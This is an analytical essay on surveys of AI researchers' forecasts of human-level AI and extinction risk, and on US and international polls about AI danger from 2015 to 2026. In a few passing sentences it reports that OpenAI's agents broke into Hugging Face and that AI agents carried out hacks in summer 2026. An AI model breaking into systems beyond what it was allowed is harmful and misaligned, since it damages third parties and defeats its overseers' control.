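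In all four surveys, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) meant machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents gave dates for HLMI, and others gave dates for the full automation of labor, when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Replies | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation | Gap |
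|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(The first report on the second survey, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), gave 2059 for HLMI instead of 2060.)

It is easy to misread these dates. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10 percent chance by 2030. The analysts fit a smooth curve to the three pairs, which gives that person's probability $F_i(t)$ that HLMI will exist by any year $t$. They then average everyone's curves and find the year when the average reaches 50 percent:

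$$\frac{F_1(t)+F_2(t)+\dots+F_n(t)}{n}=50\%$$

Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 90, 40 and 5 percent. The average is 45 percent, so their combined date, when the average reaches 50 percent, would fall after 2050. The 2042 date therefore doesn't mean that half of researchers expect HLMI by 2042. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them require judgment, so another analyst could get a different year from the same answers.

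The phrasing of the question affects the forecasts even more. In 2023, half of the respondents estimated the number of years until HLMI reached a given probability, and their answers put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within a given number of years, and their answers put an even chance 34 years away. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the same kind of difference in 2016 and 2022.

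No single date deserves much trust, then, but the shift toward earlier dates is harder to dismiss. Each survey used both phrasings, and even the later of the two 2023 results was earlier than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022. The larger pool of respondents doesn't explain the change either, because researchers from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else.

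Most of the shift came after ChatGPT's release. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved only one year earlier. It then moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months, and another five by the end of 2024. Hinton and Bengio's change of mind about timing, also in 2023, was therefore probably less unusual than it seemed.

Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing simple code, moved earlier by one year on average. Of the 18 tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in 2023 than in 2016. Researchers expected to reach the final goal much sooner, but not most of the steps toward it, which suggests that ChatGPT changed their general impression of the field more than their detailed forecasts.

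### Why would jobs take 56 years longer than tasks?

The gap was smaller in 2024 than in 2023, but it still makes little sense, because the HLMI question already covers the tasks that make up a job such as surgery.

Grace's team randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, so differences between the two groups shouldn't explain a gap of decades. The team told those who answered the HLMI question to assume that no major disaster would interrupt science, but didn't include this instruction in the automation question. Someone who expects a war or a depression might therefore give a later date for automation, but only a very pessimistic respondent would add half a century.

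A better explanation is that respondents had to think about particular jobs first. Before giving a date for full automation, they estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a kindergarten teacher will probably give a later date than someone who has thought about "every task" in the abstract. Grace and her colleagues say they don't know the cause. They could test this explanation by asking some respondents about full automation without first asking about jobs.

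The 2023 survey offered a third way to estimate the date. Researchers said how far their own area had come toward human-level performance since they began working in it. If someone's area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, the rest would take another 20 years at the same speed. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for full automation. This gives the earlier date some support, though machines could match people in one area, such as speech recognition, long before they matched people at everything.

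The gap between the two dates has nearly halved since 2022. But a writer can still make AI sound close by quoting 2042 or distant by quoting 2098, and either would be an accurate report of the same survey.

### The chance of disaster

Survey respondents also estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate doubled from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

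The median exaggerates the change because people like round numbers. Many respondents answer 5 or 10 and few answer 7, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a small number of people move. The share who gave at least 10 percent is a better measure. In 2023 three randomly chosen groups answered slightly different versions of the question, and 47, 51 and 41 percent of them gave at least 10 percent. Together that makes

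$$\frac{1321\times 47+661\times 51+655\times 41}{1321+661+655}\approx 46.5\%$$

In 2024 the figure for all three versions was 51 percent. That rise of about four and a half points is slightly more than chance would normally produce. But the response rate also fell, from 15 percent to 10 percent, and a change in who replied could easily explain the rise.

The 51 percent in the 2023 calculation comes from the version of the question most relevant to loss of control, which was about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI. The answers to this version were slightly higher than the answers about AI in general, with a median of 10 percent instead of 5. They should have been lower, because AI could also cause such a disaster in other ways, for instance if someone used it to make a weapon. The 2022 survey showed the same pattern. People often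 find an outcome more likely once someone has described how it might happen. Here, the description raised the median by as much as it rose in the 14 months between the 2023 and 2024 surveys.

Since 2016, nearly all respondents have also been asked to assume that HLMI will exist someday and to divide 100 percent probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14 percent to 9 between 2022 and 2023, while the forecast date for HLMI came 13 years closer, so researchers did not simply treat an earlier arrival as more dangerous.

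Respondents' hopes changed more than their fears. The median probability they gave to an extremely good result fell from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2022 and stayed there in 2023. Even so, 68 percent of respondents in 2023 thought good results more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists gave extremely bad results a chance of at least 5 percent.

The surveys also asked about two older arguments for worrying about AI. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 typically gave about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, the same as in 2016. Stuart Russell's argument is that an advanced machine will do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. In 2023, 54 percent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents on the whole didn't think it was more valuable to work on today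 than other problems in AI.

### Why only 3 percent name extinction first

When O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. Yet about half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 10 percent or more.

This is partly because a person can have only one main concern. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83 percent of respondents thought that false information, such as faked videos, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 43 percent said the same of a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals are wrong. If everyone in that 43 percent worried more about false information, none of them would name catastrophe as their main concern. Answers to an open question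 also depend on what comes to mind, whereas the AI Impacts question explicitly mentions extinction and asks for a number.

This explanation removes the contradiction, but a 10 percent chance of extinction is still an expected loss of 800 million lives, which ought to outweigh the harm from faked videos. Some researchers may reasonably focus on problems they can do something about. Others probably don't hold the 10 percent very firmly. In 2023, 55 percent of those asked said that other people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. That result would be hard to explain if most of the people who answered 10 percent meant it as a serious forecast.

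So the 3 percent doesn't refute the AI Impacts figures, but it suggests that many researchers who accept that AI might destroy humanity rarely think about it.

### Who answers, and what their numbers mean

Critics of these surveys say that people who worry about AI are more likely to take part. In a reply on the AI Impacts website, Grace says that the invitation describes the subject as the future of AI progress and doesn't mention risk. Respondents get $50. In 2023, 95 percent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so hardly anyone quit over the questions about extinction.

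Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. They had no obvious reason to seek out the survey, and their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5 percent, so activists can't have produced the result. But because people who had barely considered the question gave the same answer as everyone else, the 5 percent looks more like a first guess than an expert judgment.

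Grace also calculates a worst case in which the least concerned people drop out partway through, and the median is still 5 percent. That calculation covers only people who began the survey, and 85 percent of those invited in 2023 did not. For them she relies on indirect evidence. Women were less likely to reply than men and expected less extreme results in either direction. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, but they gave higher estimates of the danger, so their absence would make the survey understate researchers' concern. In 2024 she asked people who had declined the survey to explain why, and only 12 did. Two of them objected to the effects they thought such research would have.

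Portfolio reports that the survey probably also underrepresents researchers at leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less in the venues that Grace's team uses to find people to survey. Hubinger and Coxon worked at one of these companies. Their colleagues might be more worried than university researchers because they have seen stronger systems, or less worried because they chose to build them.

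Some critics also doubt that people who write "5 percent" really mean one in twenty. They cite an experiment in which Karger and colleagues (2023) gave some college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". These graduates' estimates of the danger from AI were almost a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. Grace replies that someone who means one in a million would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also wrote 10, 20 or more, and it would be strange if they all meant tiny numbers. These points are a fair defense of the median, but they give much less reason to trust the precision of any answer, and Grace herself says the figures are rough and unreliable as forecasts.

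She also concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability refers to literal extinction and how much to disempowerment that people would survive. The survey question covered both outcomes, so newspapers misreport the result when they present it as the chance that AI will kill everyone.

### Other specialists, other numbers

Estimates can differ far more between groups than they do over a year or two. In 2022 Karger and colleagues also asked several groups for the probability that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100. The median was 0.38 percent among 88 superforecasters and about eight times higher, 3 percent, among AI experts. Both figures should be lower than Grace's because they exclude disempowerment and have a deadline, but those conditions can't explain the gap between the two groups, since both answered the same question.

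Computer scientists outside Grace's surveys have also been divided. In 2022, 36 percent of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as a nuclear war, and 64 percent disagreed. In 2023, 72 percent of 216 computer science professors said they were optimistic about where AI would end up, and 17 percent were pessimistic.

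People who study the danger for a living give much higher estimates. In a February 2026 survey, the median answer was 25 percent among 59 leaders and thinkers on existential risk and AI safety who let their answers be published. They probably know the arguments better than most AI researchers, but many chose their careers because they were already worried. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave an even higher median answer, between 40 and 60 percent, before the event began.

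Interview samples can be even more selective. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a video series in which the nonprofit Palisade Research interviews 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview.

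In 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative published a Delphi study, in which specialists answer questions, see how the group answered, and can then revise their views. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 specialists put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI in the next five years at 10 percent unless people add more safeguards. Catastrophic harm here meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A bad enough cyberattack could cause losses on that scale without people losing control, so the figure is not equivalent to the similar median in Grace's latest survey. The forecast also covers only five years, which makes it more urgent than Grace's and much easier to check.

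The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose questions are mostly about AI progress. The institute reports that in spring 2026 the median expert, superforecaster and member of the public all predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks of three to four hours with 80 percent success. The groups' predictions of when it would manage eight-hour tasks differed by years. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71 percent of the panel's questions, Portfolio reports, and the median expert expected much less than the heads of the leading AI companies did. The public was also more pessimistic about AI's effects. In a 2025 Pew survey, 17 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 56 percent of experts.

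### Faster or slower?

AI researchers have changed their minds about when HLMI will arrive far more than about how fast the field should move. In 2023 and 2024, Grace's team asked which speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than now | 39% | 34% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Slower than now | 35% | 34% |

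The share who wanted progress to be "much slower" rose from 5 to 9 percent, but the total who wanted it slower hardly changed. A researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone can still want faster progress, perhaps to cure diseases sooner or to stay ahead of a rival country.

Agreement about safety research has long been broader. In 2016, 49 percent of respondents wanted society to give it higher priority. That share reached 68 percent by 2022 and rose slowly to 72 percent in 2024, so most of the increase came before ChatGPT. Supporting more safety research is also the easiest way to express concern, because it doesn't require anyone to give up a project.

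An October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews is weak evidence that researchers have since turned against the current pace of AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of those questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, but Cybernews questioned only 103 people. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of almost 10 points, so a narrow majority in the poll could be a minority in the profession. The question was also different, since someone can favor slowing the few most advanced projects and still want AI as a whole to progress faster. The break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings that followed may well have changed many researchers' minds, but AI Impacts collected its latest answers 19 months before the break-in.

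## What opinion polls show, 2015 to 2026

At least five national polls asked Americans about AI in the five weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Most of their questions were new, so the best evidence of how opinion has changed comes from the few questions that pollsters have asked more than once.

### Questions that pollsters repeated

Pew Research Center has the most regular series. Every year since 2021 it has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give these percentages:

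| Year | More excited | Equally both | More concerned | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 | 45 | 37 | 31 | 41 |
| 2022 | 15 | 46 | 38 | 29 | 43 |
| 2023 | 10 | 36 | 52 | 42 | 59 |
| 2024 | 11 | 38 | 51 | 39 | 56 |
| 2025 | 10 | 38 | 50 | 47 | 52 |
| 2026 | 9 | 37 | 52 | 55 | 47 |

Almost all of the overall change came in a 14-point jump between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Pew ran the first in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the second the following August. GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction all came between the two. A smaller survey series moved the same way. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Stevens TechPulse Report reveals increased pessimism about AI's impact on everyday life* (2023) reports that the public saw more upside than downside to AI in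 2021 but had turned against it two years later.

Pew's national figure for concern about AI has hardly changed since 2023, but only because a 13-point rise among adults under 30 offset a 12-point fall among those aged 50 to 64. The older group was much more concerned in 2023, but the younger group had overtaken it by 2026.

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone and someone who is tired of customer service chatbots can both answer "more concerned" to Pew's question. Worry about jobs probably explains much of this concern, since 71 percent of adults in the 2026 survey thought AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Pew questioned people in late June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, so its latest figure can't reflect what happened that summer.

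Monmouth University asked adults before and after ChatGPT's release how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (Monmouth University Poll, 2015) reports that 44 percent of 1,005 adults were very or somewhat worried in spring 2015. When Monmouth repeated the question to 805 adults in late January 2023, 55 percent were very or somewhat worried, and the share who were very worried had risen from 16 to 25 percent (Monmouth University Poll, 2023).

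Two polls each have their own margin of error, and the margin for the difference between them is the square root of the sum of the squares:

$$\sqrt{3.1^2+5.7^2}\approx 6.5\ \text{points}$$

The rise of 11 points is well outside the margin of error, so it is probably real. It had happened by January 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old and neither the pause letter nor Hinton's warnings had appeared. Hawking and Musk had already issued their warnings before the 2015 poll. In both years, people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried for the human race as people who had heard little.

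The share of Monmouth's respondents who thought AI would do society more harm than good barely changed, from 42 percent in 2015 to 41 percent in 2023. People can evidently become more afraid of extinction without changing their overall view of AI.

Another polling company, Cambridge Reports, asked the same question in 1987, and 39 percent of Americans already expected more harm than good. The share expecting more good than harm fell from 20 percent in 1987 to 11 percent in 2015 and 9 percent in 2023, while the share expecting equal amounts of each grew from 29 to 46 percent. These figures don't fit a history in which the public starts out hopeful about AI and ends up afraid, because pessimists already outnumbered optimists nearly two to one in 1987.

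Other repeated questions about harm and good show a less consistent trend. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that, in a series by Gallup and Bentley University, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good was 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. The rise after 2025 only returned the share to about its 2023 level, though it would look like a sharp turn against AI without the earlier figure. The exception is again adults under 30, among whom the share rose from 30 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026.

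Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's own day-to-day lives, and doesn't offer "equal amounts" as an answer. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting more harm rose from 44 to 55 percent. The share expecting more good fell from 38 to 34 percent, and the share with no opinion fell by seven points. On balance, more of the rise in pessimism came from people with no opinion than from optimists. The March sample was 1,397 adults, questioned by phone (Birnbaum, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*).

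Quinnipiac asked again in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the warnings from inside the companies. Fifty-three percent expected AI to do more harm than good, about the same as in March. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September. Each poll had a margin of error of about 3 points, which makes the margin for the difference about 4.2 points, so the rise may be due to chance.

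Answers to the repeated questions give little evidence that the events of summer 2026 frightened the public. They don't rule it out either, because the questions concern daily life and society, and Monmouth's two polls show that fear for human survival can rise while answers to such questions stay the same. No pollster seems to have asked an identical question about survival before and after that summer.

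Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll comes closest to a third reading of Monmouth's question. In it, 38 percent were "very concerned" about a threat to human survival, compared with 25 percent "very worried" in Monmouth's 2023 poll. "Concerned" is milder than "worried", which probably explains some of the 13-point gap, but the increase fits the direction of Monmouth's own trend.

### Why 73, 63 and 33 percent can all be right

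Three polls that autumn included questions about the end of humanity and led to very different headlines. The details of Politico's poll come from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and Quinnipiac's sample size comes from Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*, a Turkish news report.

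| | Quinnipiac | Politico | ABC News/*Washington Post* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | Published 30 September | 13–15 September | 9–13 October |
| Adults in sample | 1,202 | 2,064 | 2,545 |
| Subject | Future AI threatening human survival | Advanced AI destroying humanity | Human extinction due to the growth of AI |
| Headline figure | Very or somewhat concerned: 73% | At least a moderate risk: 63% | High risk: 33% |
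| Strongest answers | Very concerned: 38% | Significant risk or almost certain: 37% | High risk: 33% |

Suppose everyone has a rough estimate of the danger, and calls it concerning above 5 percent, moderate above 10 percent and high above 30 percent. If 73 percent of the public is above the first cutoff, 63 percent above the second and 33 percent above the third, all three polls would be correct about the same people on the same day. The cutoffs are invented, and real people wouldn't all use the same ones.

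The last row of the table, which counts only the strongest answers, is more informative than the headlines. The three polls are within five points of each other there. Somewhat more than a third of Americans seem to take the danger very seriously, and roughly another quarter to a third are uneasy about it. Most of the 40-point gap between Quinnipiac and ABC comes from how each poll treats the uneasy group.

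ABC's respondents also rated extinction alongside more familiar dangers. The Pulse of NH reports that 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 54 percent that it would increase economic inequality. AI agents had already carried out hacks that summer, so extinction probably seemed remote by comparison, even to people who would have called it worrying in a poll about extinction alone.

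Adding a condition to a question can also raise the share of people who agree. In a poll commissioned by the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone confident that companies will adopt safeguards could still agree with that statement. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it had some interest in a high figure, but the condition matters more than who sponsored the poll.

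### Pace and control

Americans agree more about the speed of AI development than about the risk of human extinction from AI. The AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times published in October 2026 found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who thought it too fast at 63 percent in February, and TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports 71 percent from a YouGov poll for *The Economist*.

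The February and October figures look identical, but Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16 percent did. Among those who gave a definite answer, Pew's share is

$$\frac{63}{63+19+2}=75\%$$

which is higher than AP-NORC's. The two polls therefore give no sign that the summer made people more likely to think AI was moving too fast.

Saying that AI moves too fast doesn't commit anyone to a remedy, and support for remedies depends heavily on the choices offered:

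- Reuters/Ipsos asked whether slowing down would be good or bad. Fifty-five percent said good and 13 percent bad, and the rest weren't sure or didn't answer.
- Politico made people choose between pausing, on the ground that AI is already "good enough", and continuing for the sake of its benefits. Forty-eight percent wanted to pause and 31 percent to continue.
- Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose to slow down.

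Fewer of Politico's respondents than Quinnipiac's backed restraint, probably because Politico's poll offered no moderate option. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* had already reported in 2023 that 72 percent of 1,001 voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. YouGov ran that poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation.

Most people in the CBS News poll of 2,051 adults also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Someone could want both that and a slowdown if China slowed down too, but the poll didn't ask which people would choose if they couldn't have both. Reuters/Ipsos came closer to asking about that choice, and 73 percent of respondents said safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world.

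About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The question about control measures what people value, and few would probably call human control unimportant. Someone who thinks machines will never escape control could give the same answer as Hinton. The CBS finding that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own is better evidence of fear, though even more of them worried about people using the models to harm others.

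In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of respondents said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But in a Politico poll, about half thought that leaders who warn of AI killing humanity believe it, and only 26 percent thought they were trying to make their products look powerful.

### Party and age

In May 2023, Donald Trump's voters were more worried about AI than Joe Biden's. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* describes an online poll of 4,415 adults in which 70 percent of Trump's 2020 voters and 60 percent of Biden's agreed that AI could threaten humankind. In Politico's poll of September 2026, Kamala Harris's voters were more worried than Trump's, with 70 percent of hers and 60 percent of his seeing at least a moderate risk.

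The match is partly luck, since the questions and the two groups of voters differed. But other polls from that autumn also found Democrats more worried than Republicans. ABC found that 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, and AP-NORC found that about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Politico conducted its interviews while Trump was calling the danger a hoax, and a clear majority of his voters still disagreed with him to some degree.

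Republicans are also divided among themselves. In the ABC poll, 80 percent of those who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49 percent of other Republicans. CBS, however, found that views of AI didn't closely follow party or age, and that people who expected it to take jobs were more pessimistic about everything else.

Young adults have also become more negative about AI than older adults, at least on general questions. Sixty-five percent of adults under 30 told ABC that AI was bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those 40 and older, which is consistent with Pew's and Gallup's trends. But the last clear age breakdown on AI's threat to human survival is from Monmouth's January 2023 poll, in which 61 percent of people aged 55 and over were worried, compared with 46 percent of those under 35. Young people's new hostility to AI may have much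 more to do with jobs. In Gallup's poll, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent in one year.

### The public and the experts

In April 2025, Pew published a comparison of public and expert views on AI, based on a survey of American adults in August 2024 and a separate survey of 1,013 AI experts, most of whom it found through conference programs. Forty-seven percent of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11 percent of the public. Sixty-four percent of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, but only 39 percent of the experts did. The two groups held nearly the same views on regulation, and more than half of each worried that the government would do too little.

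Many of the researchers in Katja Grace's surveys were hopeful about AI on balance but still saw a real chance of disaster, so experts' optimism doesn't show that they think extinction is less likely than the public does. The public seems to differ from experts mainly in expecting less good from AI if nothing goes badly wrong.

### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many other countries. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans. The median across the 25 countries was 34 percent.

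Optimism about AI is common in much of Asia. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Eighty-three percent agreed in China, 80 percent in Indonesia and 77 percent in Thailand, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Ipsos questioned people online, which in Indonesia or Thailand leaves out many poorer and rural people, who might answer differently. The question was also about products and services, so the answers don't show whether people thought anyone could control a superintelligence.

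Australia has some of the best repeated polling on AI outside the United States. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that the share of Australians who thought AI's risks to society outweighed its benefits rose from 52 percent in 2024 to 64 percent in 2026. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that 25 percent believed AI presented a risk of human extinction within twenty years, up from 20 percent in 2023. The 2025 figure comes from a text-message survey of 3,543 adults. The rise is modest, but few pollsters anywhere have asked about extinction more than once.

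A third Australian survey seems to contradict the first. When the Minderoo Foundation (2026) asked 2,010 adults that January whether the risks outweighed the benefits, only 46 percent said yes. Minderoo offered "unsure" as an answer, and 21 percent took it. Leaving them out gives

$$\frac{46}{46+33}\approx 58\%$$

and the same calculation for Lowy gives 65 percent. So one extra option accounts for more than half of an 18-point gap. Minderoo's 46 percent was also unchanged from August 2025, which suggests that Australian opinion was not moving very fast at that point.

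### Do people act on the fear?

Voters are much more likely to call AI regulation urgent when asked about it directly than to rank AI among their top issues. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll, published in late May 2026, in which 77 percent of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. The survey that Jain discusses began a day after Fox published that result, and only 6 percent of the 3,008 registered voters it questioned put AI among their top two issues.

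In Jain's figures, the fear of extinction also had little effect on people's priorities. Of the 27 percent of voters who thought extinction likely, nearly all (25 percent of the whole sample) left AI out of their top two issues. About 7 percent of them (2 in 27) included AI, compared with about 5 percent of other voters (4 in 73), and the figures are too rounded to tell those rates apart. One would expect people who think humanity will probably die out to care more than that, so many of them may not hold the belief very firmly.

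Open-ended questions give a similar result. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) found that 57 percent of adults rated AI's risks to society as high. When Pew asked this group to explain why in their own words, the most common answer, given by 27 percent, was that AI would weaken human abilities and relationships. Seventeen percent of the group, or about 10 percent of all adults, mentioned control. Even these figures overstate the fear of runaway machines, because they include people who doubted that governments would regulate AI in time.

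Fear of AI had more of a chance to affect votes in the November 2026 midterm elections, although AI ranked only eleventh among the issues in Pew's October poll. Worried voters would also have had trouble choosing a party. About four in ten adults told AP-NORC they trusted neither party on AI. In the ABC poll, 49 percent trusted neither, 26 percent preferred the Democrats and 19 percent preferred the Republicans. None of these polls can show that AI decided anyone's vote.

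Data centers gave opponents of AI a local issue to vote on. Two thirds of adults in the ABC poll opposed building more of them in the country, and 72 percent opposed one in their own community. Birnbaum reports from Quinnipiac's March poll that people mostly object to the effect on electricity bills, water and noise, so these figures don't measure resistance to superintelligence.

For a long time, fear did not keep people from using AI. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who never used it in everyday life fell from 51 percent in April 2025 to 38 percent in November. Quinnipiac found that, over roughly the same year, the share who used it to research topics they were curious about rose from 37 to 51 percent, while more people came to expect harm from it. In October 2026, half of ABC's respondents said AI was good for them personally, although most of them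 called it bad for society.

There is one hint that AI use may have begun to fall. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed about 1,300 adults on how often they used AI, first in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The share answering "almost every day" fell from 22 to 16 percent, and the share answering "never" rose from 16 to 21 percent. Among adults under 30, near-daily use fell from 25 to 14 percent, but each survey included only a little over 200 of them, and the drop may partly reflect that many students had no homework in July.

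## Competing explanations for the change

The polls show that Americans became more worried about AI, mostly between 2015 and 2023, but they don't explain why. An explanation also has to account for specialists, whose views changed at different times. Many scientists began to address the danger of losing control of AI in 2014, years before most people had used a chatbot, while Hinton and Bengio did so in 2023. Turing, Wiener and Good had all described this danger by 1965, when one of the most impressive AI programs played checkers.

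Commentators usually offer one of five explanations, and each makes different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Machines became more capable | Worry rises after impressive results, first among people who understand them |
| Respected specialists persuaded people | People who hear a warning become more worried than similar people who don't |
| Donors and advocacy groups built a field | Concern appears first where the money went, and grows with it |
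| Companies used danger as marketing | Warnings come mainly from people with something to sell, and stop when they become costly |
| Distrust of technology firms, or fear for jobs, spread to AI itself | People with these worries see AI as more dangerous in other ways too |

### Better machines

The timing of specialists' growing concern fits advances in AI fairly well. The warnings of 2014 followed the 2012 image contest and DeepMind's Atari program, and Hinton and Bengio changed their minds after seeing what large language models could do. Researchers' forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence also moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

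The year 2014 is harder to explain. A film prompted Hawking and Russell's article, which took its argument from Good, and AlphaGo's victory was still two years away. Deep learning probably made scientists more willing to listen to the argument, but Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others had been developing it since the 1990s.

*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) found that people became less afraid of a chatbot after a short conversation with it, which may count against the explanation that better machines frightened the public directly. The experiment took place in April 2023, when many people had little or no experience of chatbots, and some of the 220 participants talked with one that ran on GPT-3.5. The conversation also made them more realistic about the chatbot's abilities and reduced their fear of AI in familiar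 uses such as medicine, but not in more speculative ones.

*Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano. In June 2023 they asked half of 402 Americans to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering questions about AI. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, the conversation made no significant difference to overall attitudes. *ChatGPT use reduces uncertainty on healthcare AI* reports that Isaksen and colleagues (2025) found ChatGPT users more likely than others to move from being undecided about AI in health care to seeing benefits, while scepticism in general grew. People choose whether to use ChatGPT, so this result is only a correlation.

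These studies tested chatbots that answered questions. People's reactions to ten minutes with one in 2023 are a poor guide to how they would react to AI agents that can break into a company's computer systems. But the studies suggest that if more capable AI made the public more afraid, it did so mostly through what people heard about it.

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Angrisani, 2025) reports an experiment in which American adults trusted scientific advances less when they involved AI. According to Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, 744 of the 1,491 participants read newspaper excerpts about AI advances in linguistics, medicine and personal relationships, and the other 747 read about advances in the same subjects that didn't involve AI. The gap in trust was smallest for medicine and largest for personal relationships. This is odd if people distrust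 AI mainly because a powerful machine could do great damage. Many of them may instead not want AI in their private lives.

Another test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents gave a striking demonstration of what AI could do. Answers to the questions pollsters ask repeatedly hardly changed.

### Do warnings persuade people?

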